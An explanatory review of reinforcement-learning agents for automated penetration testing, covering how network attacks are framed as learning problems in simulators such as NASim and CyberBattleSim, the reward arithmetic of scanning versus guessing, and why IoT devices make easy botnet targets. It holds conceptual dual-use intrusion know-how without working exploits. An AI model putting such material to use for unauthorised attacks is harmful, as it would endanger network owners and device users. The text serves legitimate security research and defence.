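# Reinforcement-learning agents for automated penetration testing and attack, and what they mean for IoT networks

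## Penetration testing, reinforcement learning and IoT networks

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer network to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. Specialists have traditionally done much of this work by hand. Researchers are trying to automate part of it with attack agents, which are programs that choose each attack step based on what earlier steps revealed. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The same software could in principle attack a network without its owner's permission. Internet of Things (IoT) networks are an obvious worry. They connect more than 20 billion cameras, routers, TV boxes, sensors and other appliances, which their owners seldom maintain.

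### The stages of a penetration test

A 2008 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025) still uses it as a framework. During planning, the testers and the network's owner agree on rules and goals before anyone touches the network. Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers scan the network to learn which machines are running, which services each one offers and, where possible, which software version each service uses. They then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use.

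To gain access, the testers run an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a specific flaw. The first successful exploit often gains them little, perhaps an ordinary user's account on one machine. From there they try to raise their privileges, ideally to those of an administrator, and to move on to machines they could not reach from outside (lateral movement). Each machine they take may show them a new part of the network, so they return to discovery, a step that NIST's diagram of the process shows as a loop. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. A good tester can therefore put such combinations together from partial information.

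How much the tester knows about the network depends on the kind of test. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box tests, where the tester has the source code and the network plan, from black-box tests, where the tester has only what an outsider can observe. Grey-box tests fall in between. A real intruder usually starts close to the black-box end.

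Much of penetration testing was automated before anyone trained agents to do it. A vulnerability scanner probes machines and checks their responses against a database without human help. Scanners are fast, but NIST warns that they have high false positive rates, and they establish only that a flaw may be present. Testers confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Exploit frameworks, of which Metasploit is the best known, provide libraries of ready-made exploits behind a common interface, so testers can select an attack instead of writing one. Scripts can run such tools in an order fixed in advance.

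Wang and colleagues class fixed scripts and planners as separate kinds of automated testing. A planner takes a formal description of every available action, with its preconditions and effects, and computes a sequence that leads to the goal. It is more flexible than a script, but people have to write the descriptions by hand, and a classical planner also needs to know the network before it starts. Neither scripts nor planners are good at deciding what to try first when a scan turns up thirty possibilities, or what to try next when the first attempt fails, which is the part testers are paid for. NIST calls penetration testing "labor-intensive" and says that it requires great expertise. Attack agents are meant to learn how to make these decisions.

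### Learning by trial and error

For example, a small office network might have a web server, a staff computer and a database. An agent starts outside the network, and its goal is to control the database.

The *state* is the full situation at a given moment: which machines exist, what flaws they have and which of them the agent controls. An *action* is one thing the agent can do, such as scanning a machine or trying a particular exploit on it. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by the designer. It could be −1 for every ordinary step, to represent time and the risk of detection, and 100 for the step that captures the database. An *episode* is one complete attempt, which ends when the agent captures the database or runs out of steps. The network then resets. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action.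 An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and training over many episodes shifts it towards actions that brought more reward.

More reward has to mean more over the whole episode, because the early steps of an attack earn nothing by themselves. RL therefore scores a course of action by its *return*, the sum of all later rewards, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

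G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a route that captures the database on the fourth step has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2. A seven-step route has a return of about 48.5, so training favours the shorter one. With γ = 0.1, the final reward on the four-step route would be discounted to 0.1, too little to offset even the −1 for the first scan, and the agent would do better not to start. Attacks take many steps and the reward comes at the end, so designers usually set γ close to 1.

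The two main families of learning methods are value-based and policy-gradient. Value-based methods estimate the return that follows each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic example, updates its estimate after every step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose moving from the web server to the staff computer gives a reward of −1, the best estimate from the staff computer is 80, and the discount factor is 0.9. The new target for that move is −1 + 0.9 × 80 = 71. Over many episodes, these updates raise the estimates for earlier moves that lead to the database. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate these values, since a table of all states would be impossibly large for any real computer network. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly,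 making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most widely used of them, also limits how far a single update can move the policy, so that one unusually good or bad batch of episodes doesn't ruin it.

Unlike the attacker in the office example, a real attacker never sees the full state, only what scans and exploits have returned so far. Researchers therefore often model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

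Learning by trial and error also takes many attempts. Wang and colleagues consider training in real networks impractical because it takes too much time and money, and because a live network changes between attempts, which makes it hard for an agent to learn patterns. Most researchers instead train their agents in a simulator, a program that models a network abstractly, without real machines or exploits. Some use an emulator, a test network of virtual machines running real software, which is slower but more realistic.

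### IoT devices as targets

NIST defines an IoT device as one with at least one sensor or actuator for interacting with the physical world and at least one network interface (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026, *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers*). Read strictly, this definition excludes home routers, but security researchers usually include them because they suffer the same attacks as other IoT devices. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts routers, network storage boxes and printers as IoT devices.

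Estimates of the number of IoT devices are similar. Transforma Insights, a market research firm, counts 21.3 billion IoT connections in 2025 and, in figures updated in October 2026, forecasts 23.5 billion for 2026. IoT Analytics, another market research firm, estimates that there were 21.1 billion devices at the end of 2025, 45% of them in enterprises. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion connections for the same date. These totals do not measure how many devices an attacker could target. Ericsson classes 17.5 billion of its connections as short-range, mostly devices that use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to communicate with something else in the building, and an attacker on the internet often cannot reach these directly. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) does describe a growing number of devices that are reachable at public addresses,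 and cites internet-wide studies that found insecure services and lasting misconfigurations among them.

Most attackers who target cameras want thousands of them rather than a particular one, so they can build a botnet, which is a set of compromised devices under one operator's control. The operator can order all the devices to flood a website with traffic until it fails, or can route other criminal traffic through them. One way to build a botnet is with a worm, which is malware that copies itself from device to device without human action. A botnet can also grow without a worm, for instance when a central server does all the scanning and infecting.

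Mass production helps attackers. A manufacturer ships very large numbers of identical units with identical firmware (the software built into a device), so a flaw in one unit is present in all of them. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) lists the ways in which makers set the first password, one of which is to give every unit the same user name and password. Mirai, the best-known IoT malware, took over hundreds of thousands of devices with a handful of weak logins. An attacker may therefore need only a single step, repeated across the internet, rather than the chain of different steps needed against one organisation in the office network above.

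Shared default passwords may be disappearing, at least in popular new products. For *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) bought six devices from Amazon's best-seller lists, including a camera, a printer, a smart plug and a doorbell chime. They searched the manuals, apps and public sources for the kind of factory password that government campaigns tell people to change, and found none. The printer had a manufacturer-set PIN, but it was unique to the unit. Six best-sellers are a small sample and provide little evidence about the older and cheaper devices already in people's homes, but the result is a reason not to assume that IoT devices will always have default passwords.

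Updates are a harder problem. Some devices cannot be updated, and manufacturers may stop issuing patches for those that can. In a 2019 report on IoT risks, NIST points out that a manufacturer may intend a device to last only a few years, while the buyer keeps using it long after patches end. Fagan and colleagues write that people often expect IoT products to last for decades. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) cites an analysis of 122 firmware files, which found that several vendors had not patched OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after critical flaws in it became public.

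The phone apps that control IoT devices provide further, less direct evidence of neglect. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) re-examined 37,783 such apps that earlier researchers had collected a few years before. Google's app store no longer carried 23,900 of them, and another 8,690 had not been updated in more than two years. About three quarters of the apps without updates had more than 10,000 downloads, so not all of them were obscure. An abandoned app does not prove that the device's firmware is also abandoned, but probably few companies abandon an app andKeep maintaining the firmware.

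That leaves the owner, who usually has little information about the device. NIST describes many IoT devices as "black boxes" that show little of their internal state and may keep no log of security events, or none that the owner can read. Organisations' inventories often omit these devices. Van Harten and colleagues asked 28 participants to try official advice on three devices each. Participants established whether the firmware was current in fewer than half of the 84 update attempts. More worryingly, in 50 of the 84 password attempts they ended up at the password for an online account with the vendor, which is not the password the advice refers to, and in 49 of those 50 they concluded that they had completed the task.

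Sasaki and colleagues ran a free web service in Japan that checked users' home connections from outside. It reported an infection if the user's internet address had, in the previous 24 hours, contacted decoy devices or blocks of unused addresses, which infected machines reach when they scan for new victims. Of 114,747 users over 27 months, 171 (0.15%) had an infected device and 417 (0.36%) had a vulnerable one. These users volunteered for a check, so the rates may not hold for other people, and the method misses inactive malware. But a botnet does not need a high infection rate. If 0.15% of 100 million households had an infected device, that would be 150,000 households.

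After the warning, only 67 of the 171 users with infections came back for a second check, though 59 of those 67 showed improvement. Internet providers face further obstacles when they issue the warnings. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) reports that providers often lacked a current address for the customer, that the customer was sometimes a parent or landlord who did not own the device, and that many of the people they did reach ignored the problem.

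### Two disputes

The first dispute is over which kind of agent can automate an attack. Curtis and Eisty reviewed 58 studies of AI in penetration testing. Of the 54 they could classify, 42 used reinforcement learning and only four used large language models, and hardly any of the work had left the laboratory. One of their literature searches stopped at 2024, so these counts describe an earlier state of the field. Since then, the main alternative to a policy trained in a simulated network has been the language-model agent, a large language model that is given tools and acts in a loop. The two approaches overlap, because developers can also train a language model by reinforcement learning. Supporters of simulator-trained policies rely on the very large amounts of practice that a simulator can easily provide. Those who favour language models rely on the knowledge of software that these models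 already contain without simulator training.

The second dispute is whether either kind of agent would change much for IoT devices. One view is that software that adapts to each device would make intrusions faster and more numerous than a fixed script can. The other is that criminals automated these intrusions years ago with simple tools and are now limited by something a cleverer attacker would not change, such as the number of devices that are both reachable and vulnerable.

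## How an attack on a network becomes a learning problem

To train an attack agent, researchers must define what the agent can do, what information it receives after each step and what earns it a reward. Many take these definitions from the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), whose first version comes from Schwartz's undergraduate thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues call NASim the most widely adopted simulator of its kind in *NASimJax* (2026). Their program, which shares the paper's name, keeps NASim's basic task but runs on graphics processors at up to 80 times NASim's speed.

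Schwartz treated the task as fully observable and gave the agent the layout of the network. Earlier planning methods for partially observable problems could handle a single machine but did not scale to networks. Most later researchers made the same simplification as Schwartz. Cody (2022), in *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, listed twelve projects, eleven of which assumed that the agent sees the full state. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, object that gathering information is a core part of the job. An agent that can already see every flaw in the network only has to find a route through it. NASim now hides the state by default, according to its *Environment* documentation, and NASimJax also hides it.

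### The hidden state

A POMDP has eight parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, s₀, γ⟩. The states S, actions A, rewards R(s, a) and discount factor γ work as in the earlier office example, and s₀ is the starting state. The remaining parts describe what actions do and what the agent sees:

- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

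In NASimJax, the state has two parts. The first is a grid that records which parts of the network (subnets) can communicate and which services the firewalls between them allow. The second is a row of facts about each machine, or host: its subnet, operating system, vulnerable services and vulnerable processes, whether the agent can reach it and has discovered it, and whether the agent has no access, ordinary user access or administrator (root) access. A service is a program that accepts connections from other machines, and a process is one that runs locally. Only reachability, discovery and access can change during an episode.

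An agent that can't see the state could in theory keep a *belief*, a probability for every state the network might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it would update the belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

To update its belief about the network's state, the agent multiplies, for each candidate state, the probability that its action led there by the probability that the state would then produce this observation. The best possible policy maps beliefs to actions, but nobody can store such a belief for a large network. If a host runs one of two operating systems and any combination of three services and three processes, it has 2 × 2³ × 2³ = 128 possible configurations. Forty hosts have 128⁴⁰, or about 10⁸⁴, before counting the ways the subnets might connect. Researchers therefore give the agent some record of what it has seen and let training find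 a policy that works well enough.

NASimJax also generates a new network for every episode, a setup described as a contextual POMDP. At the start of each episode, the program draws a context c that determines the hosts, their software and the connections between subnets. The agent never sees c. Training maximises the average return over all the networks the generator might produce. The generator connects subnets at random, except that the attacker's machine, on the simulated internet, can communicate only with an outer zone. It also adds vulnerable software wherever a sensitive host would otherwise be impossible to capture, so every network has a solution.

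### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent has six types of action. Four are scans:

- An *operating-system scan*, a *service scan* and a *process scan* each return the corresponding facts about one host.
- A *subnet scan* reveals the other hosts in that host's subnet and in connected subnets.

The other two are attacks. An *exploit* targets a vulnerable service from outside and gives the attacker a foothold. A *privilege escalation* targets a vulnerable process and turns that foothold into root access.

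These actions depend on each other. In StochNASim, the version of NASim that Simon and colleagues built for their 2025 experiments, the target must be reachable. A process scan requires user access. A subnet scan requires root access, so the agent has to capture one host completely before it can look for more from there. An exploit works only if the host runs the right service on the right operating system. Privilege escalation requires user access and the right process on the right operating system. Even when all these conditions hold, an attack fails one time in ten.

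Each observation contains only the outcome of the last action. If the agent scans host 3 for its operating system and then scans host 4, the second observation no longer includes host 3's operating system. The observation also has four flags, for success, a connection error, a permission error and an undefined error. According to NASim's *Observation* documentation, the undefined error covers cases such as an exploit that failed by chance. StochNASim adds an ambiguity. A 1 means that a host runs a certain service, but a 0 can mean either that it does not or that the agent has never checked. Simon and colleagues defend this as realistic because scanning tools report only what they find.

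The reward for a step is minus the cost of the action, plus a bonus in two cases:

- r = −cost(a) + V_d × (number of newly discovered hosts), for a successful subnet scan
- r = −cost(a) + V_h, for a successful privilege escalation on a host of value V_h
- r = −cost(a), for everything else

In NASimJax, the agent loses 1 point of reward for a scan and 3 for an exploit or a privilege escalation. It gains 1 point for discovering a host and 50 for taking root access on a sensitive host. It gets no bonus for the first exploit on a host, even though it can't go any further without it.

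To see how the rewards accumulate, take the office network from earlier and leave out the staff computer, so that the web server connects directly to the database. Only the database is sensitive. If every attack succeeds at the first attempt, an efficient episode would look like this:

| Step | Action | What the agent learns or gains | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating-system scan, web server | Operating system | −1 |
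| 2 | Service scan, web server | Vulnerable services | −1 |
| 3 | Exploit, web server | User access | −3 |
| 4 | Process scan, web server | Vulnerable processes | −1 |
| 5 | Privilege escalation, web server | Root access | −3 |
| 6 | Subnet scan from the web server | The database exists | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| 7–8 | Operating-system and service scans, database | Operating system and vulnerable services | −2 |
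| 9 | Exploit, database | User access | −3 |
| 10 | Process scan, database | Vulnerable processes | −1 |
| 11 | Privilege escalation, database | Root access | −3 + 50 = 47 |

The total is 32 points, but the first ten steps together lose 15. An agent that stopped at step 10 would have done nearly everything right but would score worse than one that did nothing. This delay in reward makes the problem hard. The small bonus for discovering hosts helps because it is the only positive reward the agent gets along the way.

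The agent succeeds when it has root access on every sensitive host. In NASimJax, it has 300 steps to do this on the smaller networks and 500 on those with 40 hosts.

### How many actions there are

The agent has a separate copy of each action for every host. An exploit action exists for each combination of operating system and service, and a privilege-escalation action for each combination of operating system and process. The number of actions is therefore:

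hosts × (scans + operating systems × (services + processes))

With four scans, two operating systems, three services and two processes, each host adds 4 + 2 × (3 + 2) = 14 actions. A network of 40 hosts therefore has 560 actions, and a network of 1,000 hosts has 14,000. NASimJax's own networks have three processes, so 40 hosts have 640 actions. StochNASim has two services, two processes and at most eight hosts, so it has at most 96 actions.

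Under NASim's formula, doubling the number of hosts doubles the number of actions. *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (Tran, Akella and colleagues, 2021) instead states that the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of hosts. The number of possible states does grow exponentially with the number of hosts, and the number of possible attack sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 560 actions to choose from at each step, there are about 10³⁰ different sequences of eleven steps.

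The simulators also include very few kinds of software. With ten operating-system versions, 100 services and 50 processes, an agent would have 1,504 actions per host, or about 60,000 for the same 40 hosts, and a real organisation's network could easily have more variety than that.

Large numbers of actions are a particular problem for deep Q-networks, which have to estimate a value for every one. Tran and colleagues point out that many actions then have similar values, so it is unclear which to take and learning becomes unstable. Most of the 560 actions are also useless at any given moment, because they target hosts the agent can't reach or software that isn't there.

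### When it pays to look first

A scan takes a step without capturing anything. Its only benefit is that the agent chooses better afterwards, so whether it is worth the step depends on how many possibilities it would rule out.

Suppose that exactly one of n equally likely exploits works on a host, and that a scan reveals which one. Every action costs 1, success earns 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that scans first pays 1, then succeeds on the second step:

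−1 + 0.9 × (100 − 1) = 88.1

This value does not depend on n. An agent that guesses tries the exploits one after another and never repeats a failure. Success on the first attempt is worth 99. Success on the second is worth −1 + 0.9 × 99 = 88.1, exactly as much as scanning first, because in both cases the agent spends one step before it succeeds. Success on the third attempt is worth 78.3, and on the fourth 69.5. Since the working exploit is equally likely to be in any position, the value of guessing is the average of the first n of these numbers:

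- with two exploits, 93.6
- with three, 88.5
- with four, 83.7

Guessing is better than scanning with two exploits and very slightly better with three. With four or more, the agent should scan. Guessing once and then scanning doesn't change this, because it is worth less than scanning immediately whenever there are more than two possible exploits.

The designer can move this threshold by changing the costs. If an exploit costs 3 and a scan still costs 1, scanning first is worth 86.3 and guessing among three exploits is worth 84.7, so scanning is now better with three or more exploits. NASimJax uses this 3:1 ratio to discourage brute-force policies that skip information gathering. It also uses a reward of 50 and, in most experiments, a discount factor of 0.995. With these values, if the reward came immediately on success, scanning would be better even with two exploits, by 45.8 to 45.4, but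 a policy that guessed would lose little.

In StochNASim, the agent needs two scans, one for the operating system and one for the service, to identify the right exploit out of four. The scans reduce its reward by 2 points in total. Guessing wastes one and a half exploits on average, or 4.5 points at 3 points each, ignoring discounting and exploits that fail by chance. A well-trained agent should therefore scan, but scanning saves only 2.5 points per host, while each of the two sensitive hosts is worth 100, so it is not surprising that some of the agents trained there learned to guess.

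### How an agent learns that a scan is worth something

The agent does not do this arithmetic. It has to discover the value of a scan from experience, even though the immediate reward for scanning is always negative. The Q-learning update described earlier does this by passing value backwards from the exploit to the scan. In full, it is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

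The learning rate α determines how far the estimate Q(s, a) moves towards its target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). This version of the example uses α = 0.5, starts all estimates at 0, and keeps the costs and rewards from the first version.

On the first attempt, the agent scans and receives −1. The best next action still has an estimate of 0, so the target is −1 and the scan's estimate falls halfway to it, from 0 to −0.5. The agent then happens to choose the exploit that works. The target is 99, so the exploit's estimate rises halfway, from 0 to 49.5. The scan's estimate doesn't reflect this success until the second attempt, when the scan leads to a situation in which the best action has an estimate of 49.5. The scan's new target is −1 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 43.55, and its estimate rises halfway from −0.5 to 43.55, reaching about 21.5.

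If the agent repeats the same two actions, the estimates develop as follows:

| Attempt | Estimate for the scan | Estimate for the working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 95.9 |
| Limit | 88.1 | 99 |

The scan's estimate always lags behind the exploit's because it can only rise after the exploit's estimate has risen. In the eleven-step episode above, the database's value would have to pass back through ten earlier actions in the same way.

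After the first attempt, the scan has an estimate of −0.5, while exploits the agent has never tried without scanning still have estimates of 0. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would therefore stop scanning and start guessing. To avoid this, Q-learning agents take some of their actions at random. One of the two methods in the NASimJax baselines, a parallel version of Q-learning, starts with entirely random actions and gradually reduces their share to 1%.

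The agent also has to reach its first success by acting at random, since there is no value to pass back until then. This is not too difficult in small networks. Simon and colleagues ran an agent that acted entirely at random in StochNASim, and it finished in no more than about 500 steps on average. With thousands of actions to choose from and a longer chain of hosts, an agent could act at random for a very long time without capturing anything.

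The example also assumes that the scan returns the same result every time. If the network changes between episodes, four possible results lead to four different situations, and the agent has to learn the right exploit for each. Researchers hope that a neural network will apply what it learns about one host to another.

### Making training workable

Masking removes useless actions from the agent's choices. A mask is a list with a 1 for each action that is currently valid and a 0 for each that is not, and the agent chooses only among the actions marked 1. NASimJax masks actions that target hosts the agent has not discovered or can't reach. It does not mask actions that fail because the agent lacks the necessary access, since the agent can work out what access it has from its observations.

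NASimJax also masks attacks that do not fit a host's operating system and software, which is a more questionable simplification. If the mask uses the host's true configuration, it reveals what the agent is supposed to learn by scanning. In the scan-or-guess example, it would leave only one of the n exploits available, so the agent would never need to scan. A mask that uses only what the agent has already discovered doesn't have this problem.

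A gentler alternative is to penalize the agent for choosing invalid actions. CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released in 2021, originally crashed when an agent chose an invalid action, even though most of its actions can be invalid. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, added a layer that catches these actions and can deduct reward for them. The agent then has to learn which actions are invalid, which takes longer but relies less on the simulator.

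To choose an exploit, the agent needs to know the target's operating system and service, which it learns from two separate scans. Without memory, the result of the second scan replaces that of the first. An agent without memory also guesses inefficiently, because it can repeat exploits that have already failed. In the example with four exploits, an agent that picks one at random every time has an expected value of 73.8, compared with 83.7 for one that remembers its failures.

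Simon and colleagues compared five versions of a PPO agent in StochNASim:

- one with no memory
- one that also received a fixed number of its most recent observations
- one with a stored history, which keeps the largest value seen so far for every feature of every host, so that a 1 stays a 1
- one with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a compressed internal record from one step to the next
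- one with a transformer, which can look back at any part of the earlier sequence

Each version had 250 trials to find good training settings. The version with the stored history did best, converging on a good policy after about one million steps, compared with two million for the transformer and four million for the others.

The agents with a stored history, recent observations or a transformer all finished in about 15 to 20 steps, but they behaved differently. The agent with the stored history scanned and then chose a suitable attack. The transformer agent did not scan, and instead tried every exploit in turn until one worked, then every privilege escalation. The agent with recent observations matched its privilege escalations to what it had found, but still tried exploits one after another. With only four exploits per host, trying them all takes few steps, so this result probably depends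 on how little software the simulator contains.

Keeping the largest value in the stored history also works because, in the simulator, a host's software never changes during an episode. If an administrator shut down a service halfway through, the history would still show it as running. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents will eventually need to learn for themselves what to remember. The stored history does not always resolve the ambiguous 0 either. NASimJax, unlike StochNASim, deliberately includes hosts with no vulnerable services, and these can look the same as hosts the agent has never scanned.

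In the 2025 comparison, the agent with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, needed almost twice as many steps as the best agents, but it had only the latest observation to work with. For NASimJax, Simon and colleagues gave an agent both a stored history and an LSTM, and it solved more networks than an agent with the history alone in almost every setting they tried. The LSTM may be more useful for tracking an attack's progress than for remembering facts that a simple table can hold, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

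The agent can also choose an action in stages. In a network of 40 hosts with 14 actions each, a manager first chooses a host, and a worker then chooses an action for that host. This leaves 54 options to evaluate instead of 560. For a network of 1,000 hosts, it leaves 1,014 instead of 14,000. The workshop version of *NASimJax* from May 2026 tested a two-stage choice of this kind with PPO. The two-stage choice did better than masking a single long list of actions, and the advantage appeared as the networks grew.

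*An Automated Penetration Testing Framework Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits the work between two agents. A network-level agent chooses which host to test or which subnet to scan, and a host-level agent carries out a series of actions on the chosen host. Some hosts allow root access, others only user access, and some neither. The host-level agent therefore has an extra action to stop and return control when it can get no further. Without this action, it might keep attacking a host with no further flaws until it runs out of steps.

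Defensive agents can use the same structure. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), a master policy selects one of several sub-policies, and that sub-policy selects the final action. Experts group the actions in advance, and each sub-policy receives only the information relevant to its own group.

Tran and colleagues split the actions without regard to what they mean. They number 1,000 actions from 0 to 999 and train three agents, each of which chooses one digit. To take action 527, the agents choose 5, 2 and 7. Three neural networks with ten outputs each replace one with 1,000. All three agents receive the same reward, so an agent that chose a good digit still loses reward if another chose a bad one. This should average out with enough exploration, but they concede that so much exploration may not be feasible when rewards are rare or the number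 of actions is extremely large. Splitting by host seems more natural, because the manager's choice then means something by itself.

NASimJax also divides each reward by roughly the maximum available in the network, because a network with six sensitive hosts offers far more reward than a network with one, and such differences can destabilise training. Scaling rewards this way requires knowing that every sensitive host can be captured, which is one reason its generator guarantees a solution.

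### What the simulators leave out

NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* describes the program as "fairly simplified" and recommends it for testing algorithms quickly before trying them somewhere more realistic. One simplification is that the agent's list of actions includes the address of every host, even when the state is hidden, so the agent has some information about the size of the network before scanning anything. NASim's developers did this to keep the number of actions constant, because a standard neural network has a fixed number of outputs.

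NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* explains that a scenario also normally includes only services and processes for which the tester has an exploit, so nearly everything a scan finds is a possible way in. A real scan returns a long list of programs, most of them of no use to the attacker.

NASimJax's designers list five things that they left out on purpose:

- *Specific vulnerabilities.* An exploit in NASimJax is only a match between an operating system and a service. It has no software version, no configuration and no code. The policy learns which kind of step to try next, and another program would have to carry it out on a real machine.
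- *Exploit timing.* Every action takes one step, whether it stands for a scan that takes seconds or an attack that takes hours.
- *Detection and defenders' responses.* The cost of an action represents, among other things, the risk of discovery, but it never changes. The twentieth failed exploit costs 3 points, just like the first. On a monitored network, the first few might have ended the attack.
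- *Persistence*, meaning the steps an intruder takes to keep access after a restart or a password change. In the simulator, the agent keeps any access it has gained until the episode ends.
- *Data theft.* The episode is over once the agent has root access on the sensitive hosts, which for a real intruder may be where the actual work starts.

The lack of a defender probably affects agents' behavior the most. It makes brute force look better than it is, since a policy that tries everything loses only a few points. Because every training network is guaranteed to have a solution, agents also have no reason to learn when to give up, whereas a penetration test of a well-run network may correctly find no way to the target.

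CyberBattleSim leaves out the initial reconnaissance that NASim models and concentrates on what happens after an intruder has got in. Kunz and colleagues describe three types of action for the attacker: exploiting a flaw on a machine it already controls, exploiting a flaw on another machine, and using stolen credentials to connect to a machine and take it over. NASim has no credentials, which are central to CyberBattleSim. CyberBattleSim's observations also include what the agent has gathered over the whole episode, such as the known credentials and the properties of discovered machines, so the simulator stores much of what the agent would otherwise have to remember.

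CyberBattleSim also comes with a weak defender. It picks a machine at random and tries to reset it, with a fixed probability of success, whether or not there is any sign of an intruder. The attacker can lose machines but can't do anything to avoid attention. Kunz and colleagues added a defender that learns, and trained it together with the attacker. They also note that CyberBattleSim's designers cared more about comparing strategies than about whether a trained agent would work on a real network.

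More detail would help with some of these gaps. C-CyberBattleSim, a later extension, builds its scenarios from real vulnerability databases and scanner output. In its *POMDP Formulation*, the agent starts with control of one machine and discovers the others as it goes. But Cody reports a criticism that applies to any model built only from vulnerability databases, that it represents a network by its known vulnerabilities and is biased towards them. Such a model would leave out an unreported flaw, or a password that an employee left in a shared folder.

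All of these simulators were designed for an organisation's internal network, and their rewards reflect this. In NASimJax, a few sensitive hosts are worth 50 points each, and the others are mostly a way of reaching them. Someone who wants a botnet of cameras would value every device about equally. If those cameras share a factory password, a policy has no decision to learn, because n in the scan-or-guess example is 1 and trying the password immediately is worth 99, compared with 88.1 for scanning first.

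## The case for attack policies trained in simulated networks

Penetration testers make a long series of decisions with incomplete information, and most of what they try fails. RL is a method for such problems, and Simon and colleagues cite Atari games and Go, in which agents reached superhuman levels through practice. In a simulator, agents can practice quickly and with little computing power. One of Schwartz's agents completed 240,999 attacks on a small simulated network in two minutes on a single laptop core.

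The finished policy has practical advantages too. It can be small. Schwartz's deep Q-network (DQN), for example, had one hidden layer of 256 units. According to Curtis and Eisty, most RL tools run locally, while many of the language-model tools they reviewed needed a provider's online service. Running locally lets a tester keep a client's network data in-house, although it is just as useful to criminals. With its random choices switched off, a policy responds to the same observations with the same actions, so an organisation can run an identical test before and after it fixes a flaw. Because every action comes from a fixed list, a tester can log the whole attack and check each step.

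### The first agents

Schwartz tested three network layouts, each with 16 machines, two of them sensitive. An attacker had to capture at least three machines to control both sensitive ones. It lost 1 point per action and gained 10 for each sensitive machine, so the highest possible score was 17. Each agent trained for two minutes on one layout and then attacked it 30 times, with a limit of 500 actions per attempt. The table compares the DQN with a program that chose actions at random. The last two columns are calculated from the best scores Schwartz reports.

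| Layout | Success rate, random choice | Success rate, DQN | Fewest actions, random choice | Fewest actions, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 97% | 100% | 69 | 3 |
| Several sites | 53% | 100% | 197 | 4 |
| Standard company network | 40% | 100% | 118 | 4 |

On the single-site network, the trained agent's success rate was barely better than chance, but the difference in the number of actions was much larger. Two simpler agents, which stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts.

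However, an attack that captures three machines in three actions includes no scans, and one that takes four actions includes at most one. The DQN could skip the scans because it had practised on the same network thousands of times. This shows that RL can find a short route through a network by trial and error, which nobody had shown before as far as Schwartz knew. It provides little evidence about whether RL can do the harder task of working out what is on an unfamiliar network.

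Schwartz also varied the size of the network from 3 to 43 machines, again with two minutes of training. All three agents did at least as well as random choice on networks of up to 18 machines. Beyond that, the DQN and one of the table-based agents declined quickly. The other table-based agent did well up to 33 machines, but was worse than random choice at 43. In another experiment, Schwartz kept the network at 18 machines and raised the number of exploitable services from 1 to 51. This hardly affected the table-based agents, but the DQN did little better than chance, partly because more actions require a larger neural network, which completes fewer attempts in two minutes. Longer training would probably have helped, so these figures are not firm limits on what the methods can do.

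### Agents trained on changing networks

In StochNASim, Simon and colleagues generate a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode, so an agent can't memorise the network. The agent with a stored history learned up to four times as fast as the others. After one million training steps, an agent of this type averaged about 167 points on newly generated networks. That left little room for improvement, because the two sensitive hosts were worth 200 points together and every action deducted points.

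These experiments also support the claim that people can inspect a trained policy. Simon and colleagues ran the best version of each agent on the same sequence of 50 networks, counted how often it used each type of action, and plotted a typical attack step by step. In this way they found that the transformer agent was guessing instead of scanning, which they could not have learned from the average number of steps.

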